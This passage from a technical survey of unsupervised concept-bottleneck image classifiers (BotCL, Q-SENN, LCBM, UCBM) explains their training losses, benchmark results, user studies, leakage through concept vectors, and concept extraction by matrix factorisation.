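- −log(1 − σ(t̂·t̂′)) if they belong to different classes.

Suppose a model has 50 units with scores near 0 or 1, and two bird photographs agree on 30 units and disagree on 20. The dot product is then 10. The loss is about 0.00005 if the birds belong to the same species and about 10 if they don't. Pairs of the same class are much rarer in a training batch, so they get a larger weight.

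The other three losses are simpler:

- The consistency loss looks at the image features a unit attends to, in all images where its score is above average, and makes them more similar to one another. A unit should not respond to a beak in one photograph and a branch in the next.
- The distinctiveness loss makes the average features of different units less similar, so that two units do not both respond to the wing.
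- The quantisation loss, (|t̂| − 1)² for each score, pushes scores towards 0 or 1. A score of 0.5 costs 1 and a score of 0.9 costs 0.04.

By default, the self-supervision and quantisation losses have a weight of 0.1, distinctiveness 0.05 and consistency 0.01.

The contrastive loss uses class labels to set whether two images should have similar scores, so the term "self-supervision" is misleading. The loss rewards the model for giving each species its own pattern of scores, whether or not the individual scores mean anything. A male red-winged blackbird is black and the female is streaky brown, so a unit for black plumage should score high for the male and low for the female, but the loss favours giving both the same score.

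The loss for different species also treats a shared absence as a similarity. If a unit is active for 30 of 200 species, about 74% of all pairs of different species agree on it, mostly because both lack it. If it is active for 100 species, only about 50% of pairs agree. The loss therefore favours units that split the species in half and disadvantages a property that only 30 species share, however meaningful it is.

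This pressure has limits. In the example above, two photographs of one species can differ on 20 of 50 units with almost no penalty, so the units can still reflect differences between males and females. The consistency loss also ties each unit to similar image features wherever it is active. BotCL's units may therefore be a compromise between visible properties and class codes.

Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023), in *Q-SENN*, took the opposite approach and designed their model to discourage units that detect a single class. They thought the original SENN lacked accuracy and did not carry over to data more complex than MNIST. Their version has only 50 units for the 200 bird species, so species have to share units. Each species has about five non-zero weights, and every weight is +1, 0 or −1 times a common factor. If two species both have a weight of +1 on a unit, a higher score on that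 unit raises the output for both equally and does not help distinguish them.

To train Q-SENN, Norrenbrock and colleagues repeatedly compute such a head and then fine-tune the rest of the network with the head fixed. Restricting the weights so severely lowered accuracy on CUB only slightly, from 86.7% for the same network with an ordinary head to 85.9%. They also tested Q-SENN on TravelingBirds, a version of CUB in which the background reveals the species in the training images but not in the test images. Q-SENN reached 67.3% accuracy there and the ordinary network 39.4%, so the restriction also made the model depend less on the background.

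### Accuracy of BotCL

Wang and colleagues compared BotCL with SENN, ProtoPNet and a plain network that had the same kind of backbone and a linear classifier. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, which compares patches of an image with learned prototypes, ten per class, and adds up the weighted similarities to score each class. Training sets each prototype equal to the features of a patch from a training image, so the model can explain a prediction by showing, for example, the wing of a known bird that resembles the wing in the photograph.

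The comparison also included two ways of finding concepts without training on the task. K-means groups similar feature vectors into clusters, and principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the features vary most. In both cases, only the head learned from class labels.

| Model | CUB | ImageNet, first 200 classes | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 73.1% | 78.6% | 98.8% |
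| BotCL, contrastive loss | 74.0% | 79.5% | 98.0% |
| BotCL, reconstruction loss | 69.3% | 72.0% | 98.3% |
| ProtoPNet | 72.5% | 75.2% | 98.1% |
| SENN | 64.2% | 67.3% | 98.5% |
| K-means | 6.3% | 42.7% | 78.1% |
| PCA | 4.4% | 13.9% | 65.3% |

BotCL had 50 units on CUB and ImageNet and 20 on MNIST. With the contrastive loss, it did slightly better than the plain network on both CUB and ImageNet. A lead of 0.9 points is small, and the bottleneck may not have caused it. The contrastive loss gives extra training on the class labels, which the plain network did not get, and Wang and colleagues found that this loss raised BotCL's accuracy considerably on CUB, where each species has only about 30 training photographs. It is safer to conclude only that the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy in this test. De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) later found, however, that BotCL scored 17 points and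 SENN 23 points below a black-box model on CUB, in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*.

ProtoPNet had done better in its original tests, where Chen and colleagues reported accuracies of 76.1% to 80.2% on CUB, depending on the backbone. These were at most 3.5 points below comparable black-box models. But they had cropped every photograph to the bird, and without cropping their single models reached 72.7% to 75.7%. ProtoPNet also needs 2,000 prototypes for 200 species, a much larger vocabulary than BotCL's 50 units.

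Good accuracy with 50 units does not show that the units are meaningful. Eight yes-or-no units have 256 possible patterns, enough to give each of the 200 species its own code.

Wang and colleagues trained BotCL on the first n classes of ImageNet, still with 50 units, and compared its accuracy with that of the plain network. The two were close up to about 200 classes, but beyond that BotCL was less accurate. The researchers recommend it for small and medium-sized tasks.

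### A test with known shapes

Nobody knows the correct list of concepts for birds, so Wang and colleagues also tested BotCL on artificial images with known contents. They regenerated a dataset from *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), in which each image shows several simple shapes in random colours, each in its own cell of a 7 × 7 grid. Only five of the 15 possible shapes affect the labels. Each image has 15 yes-or-no labels that depend on combinations of these five, such as "shape 2 or shape 5 is present". The model is trained on the images and labels, with no shape annotations.

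The scoring starts from coverage, which the *Supplementary Materials of Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (2023) define as follows. A unit covers a shape in an image if the area it attends to includes more than 90% of the shape's cell. Its coverage of the shape is the share of images containing the shape in which this happens. The researchers then pair each of the five shapes with a unit so that total coverage is as high as possible, and compute two main measures:

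- **Completeness** is the average coverage of the five shapes by their paired units. It is 1 if every unit always finds its shape.
- **Purity** is a paired unit's coverage of its own shape divided by its summed coverage of all five shapes, averaged over the pairs. It is 1 if no unit covers any of the other four shapes.

For example, if a unit covers its own shape in 90% of cases, one other shape in 30%, and no other shapes, its completeness is 0.9 and its purity is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. High completeness alone is easy to achieve. A unit that attends to the whole image covers every shape, so its completeness is 1, but its purity is only 0.2.

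The table gives the results. ACE groups image segments into concepts to explain an already trained network, so it has no accuracy of its own.

| Units | Method | Completeness | Purity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | BotCL | 0.618 | 0.453 | 83.5% |
| 5 | K-means | 0.630 | 0.724 | 65.2% |
| 5 | PCA | 0.458 | 0.170 | 57.1% |
| 5 | ACE | 0.662 | 0.274 | – |
| 15 | BotCL | 0.925 | 0.744 | 99.8% |
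| 15 | K-means | 0.816 | 0.978 | 74.7% |
| 15 | PCA | 0.432 | 0.162 | 64.5% |
| 15 | ACE | 0.614 | 0.221 | – |

With 15 units, BotCL found the five shapes more completely than any other method and predicted the labels almost perfectly. K-means used no labels to learn its concepts, yet they were much purer than BotCL's (0.978 against 0.744). Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the backbone's features already separate the shapes well. BotCL started from the same kind of backbone but ended up with units that mix shapes.

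The labels encourage such mixing. A unit that responds to both shape 2 and shape 5 directly predicts the label "shape 2 or shape 5". Five of the 15 labels also require that exactly one of two conditions holds, such as shape 2 or shape 3 but not both. A linear head cannot compute this from one score for each shape, because if each shape raises the label's score when it appears alone, the two together raise it even more. An accurate model therefore needs some units that respond to combinations. This helps to explain why k-means, with its nearly pure units, predicted poorly.

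The test is easy in other ways. The shapes never overlap, whereas the colour and pattern of a real wing occupy the same place. The grid of cells also matches the grid of the backbone's features. Purity doesn't count the ten irrelevant shapes, so a unit's score doesn't drop if it covers one of them along with its own shape. Even in this setting, with five units for five shapes, BotCL's purity was below one half.

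### What people recognised in the units

Setting a unit's score to zero gives some idea of what the unit does. On MNIST, Wang and colleagues found a unit that responded to the lower end of the vertical stroke in a 9. With that unit switched off, the decoder drew something like a 0. Another unit responded to a missing stroke, at the place in a 7 where a stroke would complete a circle. Switching it off made the decoder draw a figure closer to a 9. Few people would list "missing stroke" as a concept, but it makes sense when the attention map shows the location.

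For birds, they used the concept scores to find the photographs most similar to one of a yellow-headed blackbird. When they switched off a unit that responded to the yellow head, more black-headed birds appeared among the closest matches. Switching off a unit for the feet changed nothing, probably because nearly all birds have visible feet. In these hand-picked examples, the model used the units as their attention maps suggest.

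The researchers also merged the units' attention maps into one heat map per photograph and compared it with six established methods for showing which pixels matter. On CUB, BotCL's map changed least when they added noise to the photograph, scoring 0.102 against 0.155 for the next best (lower is better). When they revealed pixels in order of importance to see how quickly the model became confident, BotCL scored 0.718 and the best method 0.731 (higher is better). The other methods explained a plain ResNet, so the scores reflect differences between models as well as between methods. The comparison also tests only how well the maps locate relevant pixels, not what any single unit means.

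To find out what the units meant, Wang and colleagues trained a model with 20 units on 50 bird species and showed 30 Mechanical Turk workers the highest-scoring photographs for each unit, with the attended regions highlighted. The workers described what the regions had in common by choosing from a fixed list of 30 terms for body parts, colours, textures, actions and backgrounds, or chose "None of them". The researchers marked 20 concepts by hand, such as "tail" and "breast", as an upper reference and highlighted random regions as a lower one.

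| Measure on CUB | BotCL | Marked by the researchers | Random marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that found consistent content | 87.4% | 94.9% | 21.2% |
| Agreement between participants on the terms | 0.530 | 0.595 | 0.198 |
| Overlap between concepts (lower is better) | 0.549 | 0.512 | 0.574 |

BotCL was much closer to the hand-marked concepts than to the random marks, both in whether people found consistent content and in whether they agreed on how to describe it. Its units clearly respond to regions that look alike to people, at least in the highest-scoring photographs. Agreement was far from complete even for the hand-marked concepts, perhaps because some people describe a highlighted wing by its colour and others by its texture.

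BotCL did less well on the overlap measure, which compares the answers for different concepts. Its score was closer to that of the random marks than to that of the hand-marked concepts. Many answers used the same few terms, especially "wing", "leg", "black" and "perching". Several units may therefore have received much the same description, which would make them hard to tell apart in an explanation.

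The first row of the table counts any answer other than "None of them", even if it does not describe what the unit responds to in other images. A unit that detects one species would also score well, because ten photographs of the same species have a lot in common. The study included no units from SENN or a plain network, so it does not show how much BotCL's extra losses contributed to the result.

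On MNIST, participants saw eight units and found consistent content in 82.5% of responses, against 100% for hand-marked concepts and 12.2% for random marks. Agreement was 0.581 for the units, 0.838 for hand-marked concepts and 0.163 for random marks. The units fell further short of the hand-marked concepts than they did on bird images, even though MNIST images are far simpler. One unit's highlights were so faint that most participants could not identify it.

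### How many units to use

BotCL's designer has to choose the number of units before training, and the results depend heavily on this choice. Too few units lower accuracy and, on the artificial images, completeness and purity. On those images, most measures improved up to 15 units and then levelled off. Only five shapes matter there, so BotCL needed more units than shapes to find them well.

More units also tend to mean finer concepts. Accuracy was highest with 100 units on MNIST, 100 on a 50-class subset of ImageNet, and 150 on a 50-class subset of CUB. The most accurate bird model therefore had three units per species, so species did not need to share units. Participants in the user study judged a model with only 20 units, so their answers may not apply to the most accurate one.

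BotCL failed to train with 300 units or more, which limits how far extra units can make up for the loss of accuracy above 200 classes. It may also leave units unused. Only eight of the 20 units on MNIST ever became active, so participants saw eight.

The loss weights also need care. Raising the weight of the quantisation loss lowered accuracy, because values between 0 and 1 carry extra information, such as how much of the image a concept occupies. This is a form of leakage if the unit's name refers only to the concept's presence. Strong consistency or distinctiveness losses made training fail, while moderate changes to them hardly affected accuracy on CUB and ImageNet. Wang and colleagues concluded that quite different sets of concepts may classify equally well. For photographs, where they had no list of true concepts to check against, they compared these settings only by accuracy.

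## Learning yes-or-no concepts as hidden variables in LCBM

Each unit in SENN or BotCL represents its concept with a single number, so a model with few units has little information to work with. De Santis and colleagues designed the Learnable Concept-Based Model (LCBM) in 2025 to address this. They treat each concept as a hidden yes-or-no variable: the concept is either present or absent in an image, but nobody has recorded which. Each unit also has a vector of 128 numbers that can describe how its concept looks in a particular image. With these vectors, 30 units were enough to match a black-box model on 200 classes of photographs, but the vectors also make it harder to tell what decided a prediction.

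### The training objective

LCBM assumes that k concepts, each 0 or 1, generate both the image x and its class y. If c stands for one setting of all the concepts, the probability of an image together with its class is a sum over all possible settings:

p(x, y) = Σ p(x|c) p(y|c) p(c).

The prior p(c) is the probability of a setting of the concepts before anyone looks at the image. Multiplying p(x|c) by p(y|c) assumes that the image and the class are independent given the concepts, so someone who knew all the concepts would learn nothing more about the class from the image.

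Training should make the observed images and classes as probable as possible, but the sum has 2ᵏ terms, or about a billion for 30 concepts. LCBM avoids it by training an encoder, q(c|x), to estimate from the image which concepts are present. Ideally the encoder would agree with p(c|x, y), the probability of the concepts given both the image and the class. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two are, and is zero only if they are identical:

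KL(q(c|x) ‖ p(c|x, y)) = E[log q(c|x) − log p(c|x, y)].

Here E is the average over settings drawn from the encoder. By Bayes' rule, p(c|x, y) equals p(x|c) p(y|c) p(c) / p(x, y). Substituting this and rearranging gives

log p(x, y) = E[log p(x|c)] + E[log p(y|c)] − KL(q(c|x) ‖ p(c)) + KL(q(c|x) ‖ p(c|x, y)).

The last term takes too much computation to evaluate, but it is never negative, so the rest of the right-hand side is a lower bound on log p(x, y), which LCBM maximises. E[log p(x|c)] is high when a decoder can rebuild the image from the concepts, and E[log p(y|c)] is high when the head predicts the right class. The remaining term penalises differences between the encoder's distribution and the prior.

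De Santis and colleagues expect the prior and the yes-or-no form to bring the concepts closer to human ones. However, the prior only sets how often a concept should occur, so "has a crest" and "was photographed in winter" satisfy it equally well if they are true of the same share of images.

### Why the prior applies to a batch average

The prior in LCBM expects each concept to be present in 20% of images. If the encoder gives a unit probability π of being active, the unit's divergence from the prior is

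π log(π/0.2) + (1 − π) log((1 − π)/0.8),

which is zero only when π = 0.2. Applied to every image separately, this penalty would push each unit towards 20% confidence in its concept, whether or not the image shows it. De Santis and colleagues wanted probabilities near 1 for images with the concept and near 0 for the others. They therefore average a unit's probabilities over a batch of images and compare only the average with 0.2.

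The table compares the two penalties for four imaginary units, using natural logarithms.

| Probabilities the unit gives | Penalty per image, averaged | Penalty on the batch average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 for every image | 0 | 0 |
| 1 for a fifth of the images, 0 for the rest | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 for half of the images, 0 for the rest | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| 1 for every image | 1.61 | 1.61 |

An identity in *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) explains the difference between the columns. The average of the per-image penalties equals the penalty on the batch average plus the mutual information between the image and the unit, which measures how much the unit's value reveals about the image. The usual per-image penalty therefore discourages informative units. Penalizing the batch average instead removes the mutual information term, but the objective is then no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on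 log p(x, y).

The batch penalty allows a unit to give probabilities near 0 or 1 but does not require it, since a unit whose probability stays at 0.2 also incurs no penalty. The pressure toward 0 or 1 must come from reconstruction and classification. During training, LCBM samples each score from its probability, so a unit with an intermediate probability sends an unreliable signal to the decoder and the head.

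The penalty also does not keep two units from learning the same concept. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) splits the usual KL term into the information units carry about the image, the dependence between units, and each unit's own departure from the prior. LCBM's version keeps only the last of these, so it would not penalise two units that represent the wing identically.

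A single value of 0.2 also suits some concepts better than others. If each image shows two random digits, a given digit appears in 19% of them. But CIFAR-100 sorts its 100 classes of small pictures into 20 broad groups, each with only 5% of the images. A unit that detected one group perfectly would incur a penalty of 0.09, which is small but favours broader units.

### A vector, a prototype and new weights for every image

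For each unit j, a small network turns the features from a frozen, pretrained backbone into the unit's vector vⱼ. As in BotCL, the unit has a learned prototype tⱼ shared by all images. The sigmoid of the dot product of vⱼ and tⱼ is the probability that the concept is present. LCBM draws the score cⱼ from this probability.

The head then computes the score of class i as

w_i1 c₁ + w_i2 c₂ + … + w_ik cₖ, where w_ij = φᵢ(vⱼ).

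Here φᵢ is a small network for class i that takes a unit's vector and returns a weight. A concept can therefore have a different weight in each image, as in SENN. But SENN computes its weights from the whole image, while LCBM computes each weight from the unit's own vector. A unit with a score of 0 adds nothing to any class, and the decoder receives vectors only from active units.

Vectors of this kind come from supervised bottlenecks. *Concept Embedding Models* (2022) gave each labelled concept one vector for its presence and another for its absence, mixed them according to the concept's probability, and passed the result to the head. The individual numbers in such vectors have no clear meaning, so even a linear head is hard to interpret. De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised Interpretable Concept-based Models for Text Classification*, therefore used the vectors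 only to compute weights, which they applied to the concept scores. LCBM does the same for images, without a list of concepts.

LCBM explains a prediction by showing each unit's weight times its score. For a photograph of a dark-eyed junco, a unit for the eyes and beak and another for the wings each contributed more than 1.5 to the class score. A unit for tree trunks was also active but contributed only 0.1.

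### Accuracy on seven datasets

De Santis and colleagues compared LCBM with a black-box model and with other concept-based models on seven datasets. MNIST Even/Odd asks whether a handwritten digit is even, and MNIST Addition asks for the sum of two digits. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs. The skin lesion dataset has four classes, including benign and malignant. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 backbone.

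| Dataset | Units | Black-box model | LCBM | Best other concept-based model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST Even/Odd | 10 | 98.6% | 97.3% | 98.0% (BotCL) |
| MNIST Addition | 10 | 73.5% | 75.4% | 70.5% (ProtoPNet) |
| CIFAR-10 | 15 | 81.5% | 81.3% | 78.7% (LF-CBM) |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 59.5% | 57.9% | 50.8% (ProtoPNet) |
| Tiny ImageNet | 30 | 57.6% | 57.8% | 43.1% (LF-CBM) |
| Skin lesions | 14 | 82.2% | 81.8% | 81.8% (ProtoPNet) |
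| CUB | 112 | 68.0% | 60.5% | 58.8% (LF-CBM) |

On six datasets, LCBM was either more accurate than the black-box model or less than two points behind it. On CUB it was 7.4 points behind, although De Santis and colleagues describe the loss in accuracy as always below 1–2%. With a vision transformer, a stronger backbone, the loss on CUB shrank to 0.6 points, and the largest loss was 2.8 points, on MNIST Addition.

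The vectors helped most on Tiny ImageNet, where 30 units had to distinguish 200 classes. SENN reached only 38.2% there and BotCL 33.6%. With the stronger backbone, LCBM reached 71.9%, SENN 66.3% and BotCL 64.0%, so the gap narrowed here too. These figures come from LCBM's designers, and LCBM is not among the five unsupervised models in *CBM-Bench*.

### Agreement with human concepts

Five of the datasets have human concepts to compare the units with: the digits for both MNIST tasks, the 20 broad groups for CIFAR-100, 14 types of skin lesion, and 112 bird attributes for CUB. De Santis and colleagues paired units with these concepts and computed an F1 score for each pair. F1 combines the share of images activating the unit that show the concept with the share of images showing the concept that activate the unit. If both shares are 55%, for example, F1 is 0.55.

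| Model | MNIST Even/Odd | MNIST Addition | CIFAR-100 | Skin lesions | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCBM | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| LF-CBM | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| SENN | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| BotCL, contrastive loss | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| BotCL, reconstruction loss | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

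LCBM has the highest score on every task except skin lesions, where it ties with LF-CBM. Its largest lead over the next best model is 0.27. De Santis and colleagues report a lead of up to 0.36 over LF-CBM, which they call the constant runner-up, but in their table SENN comes second on both MNIST tasks. They describe the pairing of units with concepts both as a "best match" and as one-to-one. A best match would be more lenient if it let one unit count for several concepts.

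The most impressive result is on MNIST Even/Odd, where the ten units corresponded to the ten digits even though the class labels only separated even digits from odd ones. But digits are far easier to tell apart than bird markings, and the model had exactly as many units as there were digits. On CIFAR-100, the class labels already determine the human concepts, because every class belongs to one broad group. CUB is closer to the problems people want concept discovery for, and its F1 of 0.55 means the units often don't match the attributes.

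The units appear to capture a mixture of concepts, judging by the images that activate each one most strongly. On Tiny ImageNet, one unit responds to flowers and plants, another to long, thin objects, and another to large mammals such as bison and bears. On CIFAR-10, some units roughly match classes, such as horses or trucks, while others respond to dark or light backgrounds. The reconstruction term encourages units to encode backgrounds even if the class does not depend on them. The model does use these units, though. In one example, its explanation for "cat" combined the animal's face with the black background.

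In a user study, 72 participants each answered 18 questions, half of them about LCBM's units and half about BotCL's. There were three tasks:

- In the intruder task, participants looked for the one image among five that did not belong to the same unit as the others.
- In the completion task, they saw four images from one unit and chose another image that belonged with them.
- In the naming task, they described a unit's images in one or two words, or wrote "no pattern".

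Participants did better with LCBM in all three tasks. They were up to 25% more accurate at finding the intruder and up to 64% more accurate at completing the set. The names different people gave to a unit were also more similar, by up to 0.35 in cosine similarity.

These are large differences, but De Santis and colleagues compared LCBM only with the contrastive version of BotCL, so the study does not show how LCBM would do against SENN or LF-CBM. People can also spot an intruder for the wrong reason. In one question, the intruder was the only bird but also the only animal with a black coat. As in the BotCL study, participants saw only the images that activated a unit most strongly.

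### Why only random interventions were possible

The birder in the woodpecker example could see that the unit's score was wrong because they knew what the unit stood for. A user of LCBM isn't told what unit 17 stands for, so they cannot say what its score should be. The human labels for CUB could supply values for the paired units, but at an F1 of 0.55, a correct label would often be the wrong value for the unit.

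De Santis and colleagues therefore tested what they call negative interventions, which swap scores at random. These require no knowledge of the concepts. If the model relies on its scores, accuracy should fall as more of them are swapped. The researchers switched a unit off by setting its score to 0, and switched it on by setting its score to 1 and replacing its vector with the prototype.

Accuracy fell sharply on five of the seven datasets, and the drops on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet were among the largest of any model. The swaps had less effect on skin lesions and on MNIST Even/Odd, where accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of guessing. De Santis and colleagues see this sensitivity as an advantage because supervised models with concept vectors tend to respond little to interventions unless they are specially trained.

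The test shows that the model uses its scores, but it is weak evidence of what the units mean, since swapping numbers inside a black-box network would also ruin its predictions. Switching a unit off also removes everything in its vector, so accuracy may fall because of the missing details rather than the changed yes-or-no answer.

### What the vectors can hide

The main objection to LCBM is that those details may decide the class without appearing in the explanation. De Santis and colleagues give the example of a unit for vehicles whose vector also encodes colour and size. Suppose this unit is active for both a fire engine and a taxi. The weight networks could compute weights of +5 for "fire engine" and −1 for "taxi" from the fire engine's vector, and the reverse from the taxi's. Both explanations would then show that "vehicle" counts strongly for the right class, but not the colour that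 distinguished the fire engine from the taxi.

Little in the training objective prevents this. The prior applies only to the yes-or-no scores, not to the vectors. The prototype constrains a vector in only one direction, because two vectors with the same dot product get the same probability however much they differ in the other 127 directions. If six of 30 units are active, their vectors contain 768 numbers, whereas a ResNet-18 normally summarises a whole image in 512. The objective also assumes that the image reveals nothing more about the class once the concepts are known. The vectors undermine this assumption because the head receives weights computed from the image.

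Tests of supervised models show that this can happen. In *V-CEM*, De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) trained models on photographs of faces with seven labelled concepts, such as smiling and wearing lipstick. The task was to predict black hair, wavy hair and whether the person was male. A standard CBM with a linear head got 49.8% right, and a more flexible head raised this only to 51.0%. A concept embedding model reached 64.5%, almost the same as the black-box model, although it recognised the concepts no better than the CBM did. None of the seven concepts describes hair, so the embedding model's vectors must have carried other information about the face. Their proposed model, V-CEM, has a term that pulls each vector towards one of two learned points, one for presence and one for absence, but LCBM has no such term.

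In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in concept embedding models on several datasets. Accuracy rose with the amount of class information in the vectors but was unrelated to how well the models recognised the concepts. They also cite earlier evidence that removing up to 90% of the CUB concepts from training left accuracy essentially unchanged. LCBM is more restrictive than these models, because an inactive unit contributes nothing and an active one can only supply a weight. But its weight networks can still use any information in an active unit's vector.

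De Santis and colleagues reply that LCBM remains interpretable for each individual image, since the class score is a sum of concept scores times weights. This is true, and LCBM also meets a formal standard for faithful explanations from *GlanceNets* (2022), which requires that the class score depend on the image only through the explanation. As in SENN, though, the image also affects the sum through the weights, and the sum would be just as exact if the weights determined the class score almost entirely.

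Because the weights change, people also cannot tell in advance how the model recognises a class. *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (2024) instead describes a model that chooses a logical rule for each image from a fixed set, which people can inspect and check beforehand. *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (2025) defends letting a network generate a simple formula for each input, but it also proposes that a system is interpretable if users can reliably predict its behaviour. Participants in the LCBM study judged sets of images but did not try to predict the model's output from its concepts.

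As further evidence that the vectors represent human concepts, De Santis and colleagues report a concept alignment score, which compares human labels with the vectors instead of the yes-or-no scores. LCBM scored 0.63 on CUB and 0.86 on MNIST Even/Odd, while no other model exceeded 0.27 on any dataset. The measure may simply favour vectors, since LF-CBM scored only 0.01 on skin lesions even though its F1 there equalled LCBM's. The vectors could also contain other information and still score highly.

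A more direct test would keep LCBM's yes-or-no scores, train a head with fixed weights on them, and measure how much accuracy is lost. The closest experiment to this varied the length of the vectors. On the two datasets tested, longer vectors made the model more accurate until the gains levelled off, so the extra information helps it classify. The experiment does not show how much of that information belongs to the concepts, such as the shade of a red head, and how much is unrelated.

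*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* replies more broadly that extra information is often necessary and that a partial explanation is better than none. With only 22 labelled concepts for CUB, a bottleneck that kept out extra information reached 47.6%, while a model with 500 additional unlabelled units reached 73.3% and still responded well to interventions. However, training had to include predictions made with the true concept values filled in, and LCBM has no such values.

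## Extracting concepts from a trained classifier in UCBM

SENN, BotCL and LCBM learn concepts and classification together, whereas the unsupervised concept bottleneck model (UCBM) starts from a trained classifier. It freezes the backbone, finds concept directions in its features, and trains only a gate and a head on top of them. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues first described the design in 2024 and revised it in *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2025). They wanted the bottleneck to contain the concepts that the classifier had learned. Training the head cannot change these concepts, although class labels had already shaped the backbone.

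### Concept discovery as factorisation

Suppose a backbone turns each of n images into p numbers. Stacking these as rows gives a table A with n rows and p columns. Concept discovery looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to A:

A ≈ UCᵀ.

Each of the k columns of C is a dictionary vector, the direction in feature space that represents one concept. Each row of U holds the coefficients for one image, the amounts of each concept needed to rebuild that image's features. The method uses dictionary learning, which picks U and C to minimise ‖A − UCᵀ‖², the sum of the squared differences between the entries of A and UCᵀ.

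*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin et al., 2023) showed that the common concept discovery methods all solve this problem and differ only in their constraints.

| Method | Constraint | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | Each row of U has a single 1 and is otherwise 0 | Each image has exactly one concept |
| PCA | CᵀC = I | Dictionary vectors have length 1 and are at right angles |
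| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | U ≥ 0 and C ≥ 0 | Concepts add up and never cancel |
| Sparse autoencoder | A network computes U from A, with at most K non-zero entries per row | Each image uses only a few concepts |

To see how much the constraint matters, suppose we want to extract two concepts from a backbone that produces three numbers per photograph. A photograph showing only a bird's red head gives (2, 1, 0), one showing only a striped wing gives (0, 1, 2), and one showing both gives (2, 2, 2).

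NMF can be done by hand here. The first photograph has a zero in third place, and nothing can be negative, so any concept that contributes to it must also have a zero there. The second photograph requires a concept with a positive third entry, which therefore cannot contribute to the first. Only one concept remains for the first photograph, so it must be (2, 1, 0), up to scale. By the same reasoning, the second concept must be (0, 1, 2). The third photograph is their sum, so the rows of U are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the fit is exact.

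PCA also fits these photographs exactly, but its directions are (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, −1), up to scale. The red head is their sum and the striped wing is their difference, so neither direction represents a visible part of the bird. K-means has to group the third photograph with one of the others. If it groups the third with the first, it replaces both with their average, (2, 1.5, 1), and the total squared error is 2.5.

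NMF found the head and the wing only because of the zeros. If the first two photographs gave (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2), and the third again gave their sum, the dictionary vectors (3, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3) would fit just as well as the head and wing. The photograph of the red head would then be two thirds of one concept and one third of the other. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) points out that the reconstruction error does not show which dictionary is meaningful. A factorisation therefore does not necessarily find *the* concepts a classifier has learned.

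Fel and colleagues compared three of the methods on the last layer of a ResNet-50, using ten ImageNet classes.

| Method | Relative reconstruction error | Share of zero coefficients | Change in concepts between data subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |
| PCA | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |

Schrodi and colleagues chose NMF for UCBM because earlier work had found its concepts easy for people to understand. NMF also rebuilt the features almost as well as PCA, and its concepts changed much less when the researchers used different images.

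A concept can help reconstruct the features without mattering for the prediction. Fel and colleagues give the example of grass in a photograph of a St Bernard, which affects the features even if the classifier does not need it to recognise the dog. Discovery therefore needs a second step to determine which concepts count towards which class, and in UCBM the head performs this step.

### How UCBM classifies an image

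Schrodi and colleagues used 3,000 concepts for ImageNet, 200 for CUB and 1,825 for Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. *AnyBottle*, which uses UCBM as a baseline, describes the factorisation as class-conditioned and applied to crops of the training images. Class labels may therefore affect concept discovery as well as the backbone.

UCBM does not use the coefficients in U to classify an image. It scores each concept by the cosine similarity between the image's features a and the dictionary vector c:

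score = a·c / (‖a‖ ‖c‖).

The cosine is simple to compute for a new image but is rarely zero. In the first version of the bird example, the photograph of the red head has a coefficient of 0 for the striped wing but a cosine of 0.2, because both dictionary vectors include the second feature.

Because of these small scores, a sparse head alone cannot limit each image to a few concepts. The head may give each class only a few non-zero weights, but with 1,000 classes, almost every concept has a non-zero weight for at least one of them. Schrodi and colleagues counted a concept as active for an image if its score was not zero and it had a non-zero weight for any class. By that measure, LF-CBM used 4,238 of its 4,521 concepts for an average ImageNet image, and UCBM used all 3,000 of its concepts when nothing was done about the small scores.

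The remedy is a gate between the scores and the head, which selects different concepts for different images. The published paper compares three versions, each with a learned threshold o for every concept:

- **ReLU** subtracts the threshold and sets negative results to zero, so a score s becomes max(0, s − o). With a threshold of 0.3, the wing's score of 0.2 becomes 0. In the photograph that shows both parts, each score falls from 0.77 to 0.47.
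- **JumpReLU** sets scores at or below the threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged, so 0.77 stays 0.77.
- **TopK** subtracts the thresholds and keeps only the k largest results.

(These are raw cosines. UCBM rescales them first, so its actual scores can be well above 1.)

With ReLU and JumpReLU, an extra penalty during training keeps the number of active concepts low. TopK needs no such penalty because the designer sets the limit, k, directly, at 42 for ImageNet, 66 for CUB and 162 for Places365. But this limit is the same for easy and hard pictures. *AnyBottle* instead uses its concepts in a fixed order and stops once the prediction is confident enough. In its examples, two concepts were enough to recognise a gorilla with 90% confidence, while a difficult picture of a polar bear needed 14 to reach 95%.

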